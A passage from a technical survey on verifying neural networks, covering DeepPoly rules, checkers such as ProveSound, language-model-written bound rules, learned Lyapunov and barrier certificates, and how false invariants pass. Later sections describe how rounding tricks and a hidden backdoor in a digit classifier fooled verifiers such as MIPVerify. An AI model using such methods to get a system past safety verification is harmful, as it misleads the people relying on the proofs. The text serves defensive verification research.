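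DeepPoly, a widely used method, keeps four bounds for each neuron: a lowest value l, a highest value u, and a lower and an upper linear expression in terms of other neurons. For a ReLU with input x, the output equals x if x is always positive and zero if x is always negative. If x can have either sign, the lower expression is 0 and the upper one is u(x − l)/(u − l).

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for writing such rules. The user states what the bounds mean, how each operation changes them, and in what order the verifier works through the network. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands of lines of C in an existing implementation. This matters for checking because the language separates the mathematics of the rule from the pointers and arrays.

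A tool called ProveSound then checks each rule by using an SMT solver to try to prove a single implication: if the existing bounds are true, and the operation computes the new neuron from the existing ones, then the new bounds are true (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*). The query includes only the neurons that the rule uses and leaves their values and bounds unknown, so they can represent any part of any network where the rule applies.

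This is the earlier induction argument with layers in place of time steps: the bounds hold for the inputs, and each rule preserves them.

The checker itself also uses an inductive invariant. For layers that take weighted sums, DeepPoly repeatedly replaces the neurons in an expression with their own bounds until only the network's inputs remain. The number of rounds depends on the network, so ProveSound can't follow them one by one. Instead, the user supplies an invariant for the loop, for example that the expression remains a lower bound on the neuron. Before relying on this invariant, ProveSound checks that it holds at the start and that each round preserves it. If the invariant is too weak, ProveSound may fail to prove that a sound rule is sound.

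The result covers networks with any number of layers and any pattern of connections, as long as no layer exceeds a stated size. In the main experiments, the limit was 2,048 neurons for weighted sums and 10 for pooling operations, which take the maximum, minimum or average of several neurons. A separate test measured how running time increased with size, up to 8,192 neurons. The experiments left out rules for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because checking those rules may be undecidable.

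In these tests, Singh and colleagues used a program to introduce random bugs into the rules. For their new verifiers and newly supported operations, ProveSound found each bug in under a second. Proving a correct rule took at most 5.3 seconds. This is good evidence that the checker works, but because the bugs were planted, it doesn't show how often published rules are wrong. The checker is useful in practice because programmers often modify a published method to make it faster, and the original pen-and-paper proof doesn't cover the changes.

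A sound rule can still give loose bounds. HardSwish is an activation function that equals 0 below −3, x above 3, and x(x + 3)/6 in between. The paper's rule for it seems to be missing a division. For inputs between −4 and 4, the rule's upper bound at x = 4 is 32, but the function equals 4 there. Since 32 is still a valid upper bound, a soundness check should accept it.

The same passage defines HardSwish with a "min" where there should be a "max", which would make the function 0 at x = 4. This looks like a misprint, but a solver given this formula would compare the rule with the wrong function. The definition of each operation is therefore part of the trusted base, and the file formats don't always fully specify it. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, has no formal semantics, and that its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation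 in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

### Rules written by language models

A rule needs to be proved only once, so it matters little who writes the rule. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write the rules. The model receives a description of an activation function, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two example rules, and proposes several candidates. A program checks their syntax, and a second model tries to repair any errors. ProveSound then accepts a candidate or returns counterexamples. If every candidate fails, the system scores how wrong each one is and adds the least wrong one, with its counterexamples, to the next prompt.

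One example is HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. For inputs ranging from l below −3 to u above 3, the model Llama 4 Maverick proposed the line (x − l)/(u − l) as both the lower and the upper bound. When l = −4 and u = 4, this line gives 0.875 at x = 3, where the function is 1, and 0.125 at x = −3, where the function is 0, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A sound rule needs two lines, such as (x + 3)/(u + 3) below the function and (x − l)/(3 − l) above it.

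The score comes from a sample of points, so it can underestimate an error. That affects only the search, because the score doesn't decide which rules the system accepts. But if the system runs out of attempts, it returns its best unsound rule, with a flag marking the attempt as a failure. Software that used the rule without checking the flag would no longer be sound.

GPT-5 produced a sound HardSigmoid rule without any counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more rounds. Gu and colleagues chose this function because they believed no sound DeepPoly rule for it existed, so the models couldn't have memorised one. But Singh and colleagues had reported verifying such a rule earlier in 2025, which weakens the evidence that the models worked the rule out themselves.

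ProveSound couldn't check the rules for three smooth functions (GELU, ELU and the sigmoid), so the researchers checked those by hand and seem to have missed at least one mistake. The caption for the GELU rule takes the lowest output from the lower end of the input range and the highest from the upper end, as if GELU always increased. But GELU decreases until x is about −0.75 and then increases. For inputs between −2 and −1, the caption's method gives a lower bound of about −0.05 and an upper bound of about −0.16. No number satisfies both, so a verifier that used these bounds could "prove" anything, just as it could with the candidate "false". The linear expressions in the same caption are correct, and the code may not follow the caption. Still, an automatic check would be expected to catch this kind of error. Some solvers can handle smooth functions to within a small tolerance, and Gu and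 colleagues cite an earlier tool, LinSyn, that uses one to check linear bounds.

### Choosing what the generator may supply

The designer of a verifier can often choose which kind of suggestion it accepts. For example, the verifier can take a slope from the generator and compute a neuron's lower bound itself, rather than accept a lower bound that may be false. A bad slope weakens the bound without making it false, so the worst result is "unknown".

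A verifier can even correct some proposed invariants instead of checking that they are preserved. For the recurrent network with one memory unit, the argument showing that m ≤ 3(t − 1) is inductive works for any slope of at least 3. A verifier could therefore raise any smaller proposed slope to 3 and skip the preservation query. This would replace the false bound m ≤ t − 1 with the true bound m ≤ 3(t − 1).

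Somebody first has to prove that every value in the allowed range is safe, which may be difficult. The limit of 3 applies only to this network and these inputs. With several memory units, the bounds depend on each other, and there may be no simple range to check. The verifier also has to compute the bounds itself, so the code that computes them becomes part of the trusted base.

Accepting only slopes also limits what a good generator can contribute. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), the best slope gives an upper bound of 1/2, although the output is never positive. A verifier that accepts only slopes can't prove that the output stays below 0.1 without splitting the problem into cases. If the generator could propose the lemma "the output is never positive", the bound would follow immediately, but the verifier would have to prove the lemma.

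## How do learned and heuristic generators produce false invariants?

A generator can propose a false invariant even if its code has no bugs and nobody is trying to deceive the verifier (the next section covers deliberate attempts). An invariant's conditions must hold at every state in a region, which usually contains infinitely many states. Generators work with something easier, such as sampled states, rounded numbers or a simplified model of the system, so a candidate can meet the easier requirement and still be false.

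### Gaps between samples

Suppose a candidate is valid exactly when a function h is never negative between 0 and 1, and the generator tests the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Let h(x) = |x − 0.505| − 0.002, which a network with two ReLU units can compute. Among the tested points, h is smallest at 0.50 and 0.51, where it equals 0.003, so every test passes. But h is negative between 0.503 and 0.507, so the candidate is invalid.

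Tests at separate points can prove the condition if h can't change too quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. With a grid spacing of 0.01, every point lies within 0.005 of a grid point. If L is 10, h can fall by at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 over that distance, so a value above 0.05 at every grid point rules out a violation. The example function has L = 1 and would need a value above 0.005 at every grid point. Its value is only 0.003 at two of them, so the stricter test rejects it.

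The constant L must be a proven upper bound, because an estimate from samples could miss a steep stretch, just as the tests missed the gap. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses this argument to extend results from recorded states to their unsampled neighbours, and computes the constant for its network with a dedicated tool. A looser bound requires a larger margin or a finer grid, so *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) tests ways to tighten it.

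The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 101 points per variable, two variables need 10,201 points and six need about a trillion. The margin also has to grow, because the middle of a six-dimensional cell is about 0.012 from the nearest grid point. With L = 10, each value must exceed 0.12 instead of 0.05.

Lyapunov functions are also hard to check on a grid, because their rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the equilibrium and leaves no margin there. For the system ẋ = −x, the function V(x) = x² falls at the rate 2x². Between −1 and 1 this rate has Lipschitz constant L = 4, so a grid with spacing 0.01 needs a margin above 0.02, and every grid point within 0.1 of the origin fails the check.

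### Training first and checking afterwards

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, combined training on samples with a solver that searches the whole region. Their learner adjusts a controller and a network V together. It penalizes V for being negative or rising at each sampled state, and for being nonzero at the equilibrium. They call the average penalty the Lyapunov risk.

A true Lyapunov function has a risk of zero, but so does the function that is 0 everywhere, which does not prove stability. Zero risk therefore doesn't prove that a candidate is a Lyapunov function, however many samples the learner uses. Chang and colleagues pass each candidate V to dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, which searches for states where V is not positive or not falling. The learner adds the states the solver finds to the training set and trains again. On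 four control problems, including an inverted pendulum and a landing aircraft, the solver took about 0.5 to 7 per cent of the combined running time.

Repeatedly training on counterexamples doesn't always succeed. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that without a good starting candidate, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Its method therefore uses a first stage to find a controller and function that almost work.

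Later papers give some idea of how often trained candidates fail. According to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), FOSSIL, a tool that runs the same kind of loop, often needs many rounds, each with up to 1,000 passes over the training data. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) ran FOSSIL on 100 versions of a car-control problem. FOSSIL found a valid certificate within two seconds for 78 versions, and for three it found none within 200 seconds. A network trained in advance to propose certificates for this family of problems raised the two-second success rate to 99 per cent, with dReal checking each proposal.

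In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, some trained certificates failed the preservation condition, and all that passed it also passed the other two conditions. These results don't give a general failure rate, because a learn-and-check loop discards failed candidates and most papers report only the final one.

### Rounded coefficients

An older kind of generator uses numerical optimisation to search for polynomial certificates. A sum of squares, such as (x − 1)² + y², is never negative, so the generator requires certain polynomials to be sums of squares. It solves for the coefficients with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices.

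The solver works with rounded numbers, so its answer satisfies the equations only approximately. Suppose the exact answer is x² − 2x + 1, which equals (x − 1)² and is never negative, and the solver returns 0.99999999 in place of the 1. The new polynomial is (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁸, which is negative whenever x is within 0.0001 of 1.

Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) describe one such failure in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*. For a system with two variables, the tool SOSTOOLS returned a candidate certificate and reported success, with its numerical-error indicator at 0. But their plot showed the system crossing the supposed barrier into the region that contains the unsafe states. They warn that such errors become more likely with larger matrices and higher-degree polynomials.

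Their remedy is to recheck each candidate with symbolic algebra. The returned coefficients are finite decimals, so they can be treated as exact fractions. Their program, CADpsd, then decides without rounding whether a polynomial is ever negative. The running time of the general method behind it can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, but they report that CADpsd finishes within seconds for degrees up to 6 and fewer than five variables. In four case studies it took between 0.2 and 20.5 seconds. CADpsd can reject a candidate that is only slightly wrong, and they leave the repair of such candidates to future work.

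An exact check still depends on the formula it receives. The unsafe set in this example is printed as x₂ + (x₂ − 1)² ≤ 0.09, but the first term should presumably be x₁². The left side of the printed formula is never less than 0.75, so the printed set is empty and any function would pass the safety condition.

Chang and colleagues also ran sum-of-squares certificates for their own control problems through dReal. Only the one for the inverted pendulum passed.

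### Relaxed conditions

Some generators and checkers replace a condition with a weaker one that is easier to prove. The result can still be useful, as long as nobody reports it as a proof of the original condition.

A common relaxation leaves out a region around the equilibrium, where the margin disappears. Chang and colleagues check only states whose squared distance from the equilibrium is at least ε, and describe disturbances within the excluded ball as physically insignificant. Their final checks used ε = 0.04 or 0.01, which excludes a ball of radius 0.2 or 0.1. For the two-link robot, the ball's radius was a fifth of the whole region's radius of 0.5. During training they used ε = 0.25, which under the printed definition would exclude all of the robot's region except its outer edge.

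The proof shows that V decreases outside the excluded ball around the equilibrium, so runs from a suitable starting region must reach the ball. They may leave it again, but V can't then exceed its maximum over the ball. The proof doesn't show that the runs converge to the equilibrium. Take the system ẋ = 0.01x − x³ with V(x) = x². V decreases whenever x is more than 0.1 from the origin, so a check that excludes points within 0.2 of the origin will pass. But the origin repels nearby runs, which converge to 0.1 or −0.1.

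Li and colleagues exclude a set of the form V ≤ c, instead of a ball, from the region where V must decrease. V is decreasing at the edge of this set, so a run that enters it can't leave. They have to exclude something because V can't decrease at its minimum, and training rarely puts that minimum exactly at the equilibrium.

A second proof can cover the missing region. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses a quadratic function close to the equilibrium and a neural one further out. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) takes a similar approach for a controller that levitates an iron ball. dReal checks the main region, and near the equilibrium the proof uses a linear approximation of the system and a bound on its error. In the example above, the linear approximation is ẋ = 0.01x, which shows that the origin repels nearby trajectories.

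Another relaxation replaces a function in the system's equations with a simpler one. In *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018) study a cart with a rotating arm and replace sin(x) with a cubic polynomial that they call "quite accurate" between −2 and 2. Their proof is about the polynomial system, and applying it to the real cart requires accounting for the approximation error.

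A small approximation error can lead a generator to propose a false invariant. Suppose x changes at the rate sin(x) − x/2, starts between 0 and 1.7, and is unsafe at 1.8 or above. If the generator approximates sin(x) by the first two terms of its series, x − x³/6, the rate at x = 1.75 is about −0.02, so x ≤ 1.75 appears to be an invariant. With the true sine, the rate is about +0.11, and x climbs past 1.8 towards 1.9. A sound check would instead use an upper bound on the sine, such as x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 for positive x. This bound allows a rate of about +0.12 at 1.75, so the check rejects the candidate.

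The third relaxation is the small tolerance δ that the solver dReal uses because exact answers are impractical or impossible to compute for many nonlinear formulas. dReal returns either UNSAT, meaning that the exact formula has no solution, or δ-SAT, meaning that a slightly weakened formula has one. For example, to prove that x² + 0.001 is always positive, the solver searches for an x with x² + 0.001 ≤ 0. With δ = 0.01, it may return δ-SAT because x = 0 satisfies x² + 0.001 ≤ 0.01.

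A δ-SAT result may be a false alarm, but the tolerance can never turn a real violation into UNSAT. The check is therefore incomplete but still sound, unless the verifier accepts δ-SAT as a pass.

For the aircraft and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues relaxed the condition before passing it to dReal, to avoid numerical problems in the solver. An UNSAT answer then proves only the relaxed condition. If that condition allowed V to rise at a rate of 0.001, V could rise by 1 over 1,000 units of time. The paper refers readers to the project's website for the effect of the relaxation.

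### Checking the wrong domain

Solvers usually need a bounded region, so researchers often check that V falls everywhere in a box. This doesn't show that runs stay in the box. For example, if ẋ = y − 0.1x and ẏ = −x − 0.1y, runs spiral in towards the origin, and V = x² + y² falls everywhere except at the origin. But a run that starts at the corner (1, 1) of the square from −1 to 1 leaves the square at once, because x is growing at a rate of 0.9. The check didn't cover the region outside the square, so it doesn't constrain what the run does there.

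The usual solution is to claim invariance only for a set of the form V < c, here a disc, that lies well inside the box. In continuous time, a run would have to cross the edge of the box to escape. V is higher on that edge than anywhere in the set, so a run that starts in the set and along which V falls can't reach the edge. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) therefore checks separately that its function exceeds c on the whole boundary.

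In discrete time, a run can leave a region without landing on its boundary. Suppose the update rule halves x when it is within 0.8 of the origin and sends every other x in the box from −1 to 1 to the point 2. Let V equal |x| in the box and dip to 0.5 at x = 2. Then V decreases at every step that starts in the box, except at the origin. The set V < 1 therefore appears safe, but a run that starts at 0.9 moves to 2, outside the box.

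In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) object that, for this reason, the regions certified by several earlier methods are "not guaranteed to be invariant". They count the method of Chang and colleagues among these, but it works in continuous time, where runs can't jump.

Even in discrete time, a state can jump out of the region only if the update rule is discontinuous or the region is in several pieces. If the rule is continuous and the region is in one piece, we can move the starting state gradually through the region from the equilibrium to a state that jumps out. The next state then moves gradually from the equilibrium to outside the box, so it must cross the box's edge. V is higher there than anywhere in the region, which contradicts the condition that V falls at each step. But a trained V can have several separate dips, so a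 verifier can't assume that the region is in one piece.

Yang and colleagues instead check together that the next state stays in the box and that V decreases. Both conditions need to hold only where V is below the chosen level, which makes the check easier and can certify a larger region. In their example, where each step multiplies the state by 0.9, the older method certifies a disc and theirs certifies the square around it.

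*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) solves the problem with a larger outer region that contains every possible next state. It finds the lowest value of V between the inner and outer regions and claims only states below that value. As printed, the claim covers all such states, including any beyond the outer region. The argument works if the claim is limited to states in the inner region.

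### What a clean random sample proves

Random samples can bound how often a condition fails, but they can't prove that it holds everywhere. Suppose a randomly drawn state violates the condition with probability p. The chance that N independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were larger than ln(1/b)/N, this chance would be below b. So if all N samples pass, we can say with confidence 1 − b that p is at most ln(1/b)/N. For 10,000 samples and b = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014.

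This result is useful because it needs no Lipschitz constant and doesn't depend on the number of state variables. In the first example, 10,000 random points would almost certainly include one in the gap, which is 0.004 wide. But the probability applies to the distribution the samples are drawn from, and a run of the system may visit states with very different frequencies.

Suppose x starts at 0, increases by 0.0001 at each step, and is unsafe at 0.9 or above. The false candidate invariant x ≤ 0.5 satisfies initiation and safety. Preservation fails only for x between 0.4999 and 0.5, which is 0.01 per cent of the states between 0 and 1. If 10,000 states are sampled at random from that range, they have a 37 per cent chance of all missing this interval. Yet every run passes through it and reaches the unsafe states after 9,000 steps.

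The bound can also be weak in the part of the space that matters. In the cart-pole system of Li and colleagues, the region from which the controller provably works fills less than 1 per cent of the training domain. A violating set that fills 0.14 per cent of the domain could take up a seventh or more of that region. Sampling whole runs from the expected starting states avoids both problems and needs no invariant, but it covers only runs of the sampled length, and a small share of those may still fail.

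The simple bound also requires the candidate to be fixed before the samples are drawn. If a generator fits the candidate to the samples, the candidate will pass on them even if it is false. For example, a generator might take N random numbers and propose that all future ones will lie between the smallest and the largest. The chance that more than a share p of the distribution lies outside this range is (1 − p)ᴺ + Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. For 10,000 samples and p = 0.0014, this is about 15 times the first term, which is the simple bound. The remedy is either to draw fresh samples after training or to use a bound that accounts for the fitting.

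The scenario approach fits a candidate to samples in this way, replacing "for every state" with "for every sampled state" and solving the resulting optimisation problem. For linear and other convex problems, a standard theorem extends the calculation above by adding one term for each further adjustable coefficient. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural network training, which isn't convex.

Hu, Lopata and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach*, use sampling only to generate candidates, then check each one with the SMT solver Z3. If even the sampled problem has no solution, no certificate of the chosen form exists, because the full problem is stricter. Across the 33 settings in their two main tables, they report 23 verified certificates, seven Z3 timeouts, and three cases where the method found no valid certificate.

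One of their printed certificates still has the kind of gap that sampling leaves between the points it checks. The certificate is for a circuit of two quantum bits, where q is the probability of measuring both bits as zero. It must be at most zero on all initial states, which are those with q ≥ 0.9. At the first step it equals 10.5928 − 11.7690q, which is 0.0007 at q = 0.9 and stays positive until q is about 0.90006. Rounding in the printed digits could account for only about 0.0001 of the 0.0007.

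A likely cause is that the optimiser fitted the function tightly to the sampled states, none of which lay exactly on the boundary. Z3 should have rejected the printed version, so it may have checked a different one. The circuit is still safe, because subtracting 0.001 from the certificate at every step makes it satisfy all the conditions.

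## Can a false invariant be made to pass on purpose?

The false invariants in the previous section were accidental, but an attacker might want one to pass, for example to win approval for an unsafe controller. There seems to be no documented case of a generator deliberately giving a neural network verifier a false invariant. The threat is inferred from experiments in which researchers misled verifiers by other means, mainly by building networks whose rounding errors the verifiers missed.

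### What an attacker could control

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do | Does a full check of the three conditions stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | Propose false candidates | Yes |
| The generator's training data | Make false candidates more likely | Yes, if the proof itself doesn't use the data |
| The network under test | Supply a network that behaves differently once deployed | Only if the check models the deployed arithmetic |
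| The statement to be proved | Replace it with an easier one | No |
| The submitted proof | Leave out a step or assume the conclusion | Yes, if the checker examines every step and assumption |

A malicious generator threatens soundness no more than a careless one does. It can obtain a false proof only by submitting a candidate that exploits a fault in the checker, such as coefficients that cause errors in the checker's arithmetic.

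Tampering with the training data usually gives the attacker no more power than that. But if the same data train the controller, the attacker also influences the network being verified. Some methods have no equations for the system and build their model of it from recorded states. False recordings then change the condition Next, so the checker verifies the candidate against a model that doesn't match the real system.

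### Repeated attempts against a weak check

A weak check can accept a false invariant even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose the check tests 10,000 random states, and a false candidate violates preservation on 0.07 per cent of all states. The candidate passes with probability (1 − 0.0007)^10,000, or about 0.0009. If the generator submits 5,000 such candidates and the check draws new samples each time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9991^5,000, or about 99 per cent.

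The search usually stops at the first success, so the user sees only a candidate that passed. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a true invariant, the rest are false ones of this kind, and the check rejects 99.9 per cent of the false ones. The check then accepts about ten false candidates for every true one it accepts, so about 91 per cent of the accepted candidates are false. If the property itself is false, no valid candidate exists, and every accepted candidate is false.

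Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to about 19,000 keeps the total risk over 5,000 attempts below 1 per cent, because each false candidate then passes with a probability of at most 2 in a million. But this assumes that every false candidate fails on at least 0.07 per cent of states, and the generator may produce candidates that fail on fewer. The attempts also needn't be random, since a learner that trains on the checker's counterexamples moves towards candidates that the checker can't refute, including false ones that fail only on states the checker doesn't test.

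A sound check never accepts a false invariant, however many candidates are tried. This holds only if the program that implements the check is also sound. If a bug makes it accept one false candidate in a billion, a long enough search will probably find one.

### How rounding changes the answer

The most studied weakness of this kind is rounding. Double-precision numbers store about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹⁶, they are spaced 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it down to 10¹⁶. Computing (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ therefore gives 0 instead of 1. Subtracting first, as in (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, gives the correct answer of 1.

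A difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic can make an invariant true of the verifier's model but false of the running system. In the network-controlled counter from the first section, every step preserves the condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 if and only if the network's output at s = 3 is non-negative, which makes the counter reset. Suppose the network computes that output as (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ − 0.5. The exact value is 0.5, so a checker that uses exact arithmetic accepts the invariant. The deployed network evaluates the expression from left to right in double precision and gets −0.5, so the counter moves on to 4.

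The verifier's own rounding error can also let a false invariant pass. If the output is 0.5 − ((10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶), its exact value is −0.5 and the invariant is false. A verifier that evaluates the expression in the order written, rounding at each step, gets 0.5 and accepts the invariant. If the deployed program cancels the large numbers first, it gets −0.5 and the counter leaves its range.

### Experiments that misled verifiers

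*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that turns a query about a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program. This method always gives the right answer in exact arithmetic, but the solver rounds, and the user has little control over the order in which it adds numbers.

The researchers built a small network whose behaviour depended on large numbers cancelling. They tested 8,500 versions of it with three different solvers, and all three missed the unsafe inputs every time. They then added the small network to a classifier of handwritten digits as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input pattern. Slightly brightening one corner pixel changed each prediction to the next digit.

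MIPVerify checked, for each test image, whether changing every pixel by at most 0.1 could cause a wrong answer. It reported that this was possible for 4.38 per cent of the images, the same as for the original classifier, but the true figure was 100 per cent. Two standard attack programs, which search for bad inputs without proving anything, found the backdoor, one on more than 30 per cent of images and the other on more than 90 per cent. Both missed it when the trigger pattern was more complex.

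In less systematic tests of other verifiers, nnenum wrongly certified 180 of 980 images as safe, and DeepPoly combined with a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 33. ReluVal, an older tool that computes with intervals, found the unsafe inputs of the small network, although the researchers saw signs in its code that another attack might work.

Zombori and colleagues also tested a defence that adds random noise of at most one part in a billion to every weight. The noise left the classifier's accuracy unchanged but stopped the large numbers from cancelling exactly. In about half of all cases it disabled the backdoor permanently. When the backdoor survived, MIPVerify now found it for 98.3 per cent of the test images. The researchers offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

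An attacker may not need to alter the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) considers one attacker who can choose only the inputs and another who can also choose the network. For the first, Jia and Rinard trained two image classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs and again used MIPVerify. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove it safe, then made tiny random changes to a nearby image until rounding changed the network's answer.

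They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of computing the same network layer, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them they found an image that refuted the verifier's claim. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm that rounds more than the other four methods, accounted for 32 of the 82. The attack succeeded far more often on colour photographs (66 of 160 cases) than on handwritten digits (16 of 160).

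Jia and Rinard found that CROWN, a less precise verifier, was harder to mislead in this way because its bounds were too loose to prove any of the brightness-adjusted digit images safe. But when they designed the network themselves, CROWN wrongly certified it, and they found a refuting input for all five ways of computing the layer.

They also reject proving safety for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999. This margin protects against rounding only if someone has proved that the error is smaller than the margin, and an attacker who controls the network can make the error larger.

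The attack of Zombori and colleagues depends on errors inside the solver, so a verifier with sound interval bounds would avoid it. Szász and colleagues showed that such a verifier can still be wrong about the deployed network. They built networks whose behaviour depends on where they run, such as on the hardware's precision or the order of additions. These networks classify normally under exact arithmetic but swap the classes in a certain environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Computing the bounds carefully doesn't help, because they may bound only the exact result. In their example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the interval from 1 to 1 correctly bounds the exact result but excludes the 0 that single precision produces.

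All three studies concern single-pass queries, and none involves an invariant. But the preservation check for the counter is also a single-pass query, so a verifier with the same weakness could accept a false invariant. To exploit this, an attacker would need to control the network rather than the generator.

### Outward rounding and exact arithmetic

One defence is outward rounding. The verifier stores an interval instead of a single number and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the exact value stays inside. For (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, the interval runs from 0 to 2. Subtracting 0.5 gives −0.5 to 1.5, which includes negative numbers, so a verifier using this method would not certify the counter.

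Few verifiers round outward consistently. PyRAT is one of the exceptions, according to Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. Other tools round outward while computing bounds, then pass the hard cases to a mixed-integer solver that may not do so. In preliminary experiments, Tsao and Talbot found unsound results from several leading verifiers.

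Outward rounding also guarantees only that the interval contains the exact value. A verifier that first simplified the counter's output to (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 − 0.5 would get an interval containing only 0.5 and accept the invariant, although the deployed network outputs −0.5. Such simplifications are common. Jia and Rinard note that verifiers usually merge some layers for speed, so they add numbers in a different order from the network.

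A verifier can instead avoid rounding by computing with fractions. This is slow for large networks but more practical for a small proof checker, as a later section explains. It removes the verifier's rounding errors but not those of the deployed network.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested how much this matters for a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier certifies an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than a Lipschitz constant times the permitted change. The constant is usually much larger than necessary, so the slack might absorb any rounding.

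For three ordinary networks, the certificates held in practice. A search found no certified test image that a change within the usual limits would cause to be classified differently. False certificates did exist, but for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then modified the networks so that large numbers cancelled in the last layer. The exact outputs and the certificates hardly changed. The modified digit classifier was right on 98.33 per cent of test images, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. For the other two networks, which classify clothing and colour photographs, it refuted 204 and 370. The search could have missed other false certificates.

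### Modelling the deployed arithmetic

To close the remaining gap, the proof must cover the arithmetic that the network uses when it runs. Murray keeps the exact analysis and adds a proven limit on how far rounding can move the outputs. The winning class's lead must exceed the old threshold by at least that amount. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the search refuted. It correctly certifies nothing on the modified networks, where rounding could change any answer.

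In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified falls from 95.40 to 95.31 per cent for the digit classifier, and from 35.95 to 27.52 per cent for colour photographs. In 64-bit arithmetic, the share does not fall. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certifies nothing because rounding errors are much larger.

An invariant can allow for rounding in a similar way. Suppose a memory unit replaces its value m with m/2 + x, where x lies between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic, "m lies between −2 and 2" is inductive, but a step from m = 2 with x = 1 gives exactly 2, so a rounding error of up to d per step could take m to 2 + d. The wider range from −(2 + 2d) to 2 + 2d is inductive even with rounding, because half of 2 + 2d, plus 1, plus d is again 2 + 2d. The accumulated error stays bounded over a long run because the invariant already includes the effect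 of all earlier errors.

Another approach is to verify the program code instead of a mathematical description of the network. This catches faults that don't appear in exact arithmetic. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic, can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. It equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

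But general-purpose software verifiers handle neural networks poorly. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. A more detailed model is therefore not enough if the verifier is unreliable.

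The deployed arithmetic may also vary from run to run, because graphics processors split long sums among many units and can combine the parts in different orders. Zombori and colleagues point out that a proof must then cover every possible order, and that the number of orders can grow exponentially. A designer could fix the order, but according to *TAO* (2025), making runs reproducible reduces speed and requires engineering work.

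Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network so that every weight and internal value is a multiple of a fixed number. If that number is large enough compared with the possible rounding error, the program can round each result back to the exact answer, so the verifier and the deployed network agree. However, researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

### Changing the statement

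An attacker who can edit the statement doesn't need a false invariant at all. The toy recurrent network from the second section reads inputs between −3 and 3 for five steps, and the designer wants to prove that its output stays below 10. That claim is false, but small changes turn it into something provable:

- **A weaker property.** If the limit becomes 16, the bound m ≤ 3(t − 1) passes all three checks.
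- **A narrower domain.** If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the bound m ≤ t − 1 passes, although it failed for the original network. The output then never exceeds 5.
- **An extra assumption.** If the statement says that the memory never exceeds 6, the output can't exceed 6 + 3 = 9.
- **An unfinished proof.** Proof assistants, which are programs that check written proofs step by step, usually let the user leave a step unproved and continue. If the missing step is the bound on the memory, everything else can be correct.

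In the first two cases, the checker correctly accepts a true invariant, but for a different question from the one intended. In the other two, it proves only that the conclusion follows from a false premise.

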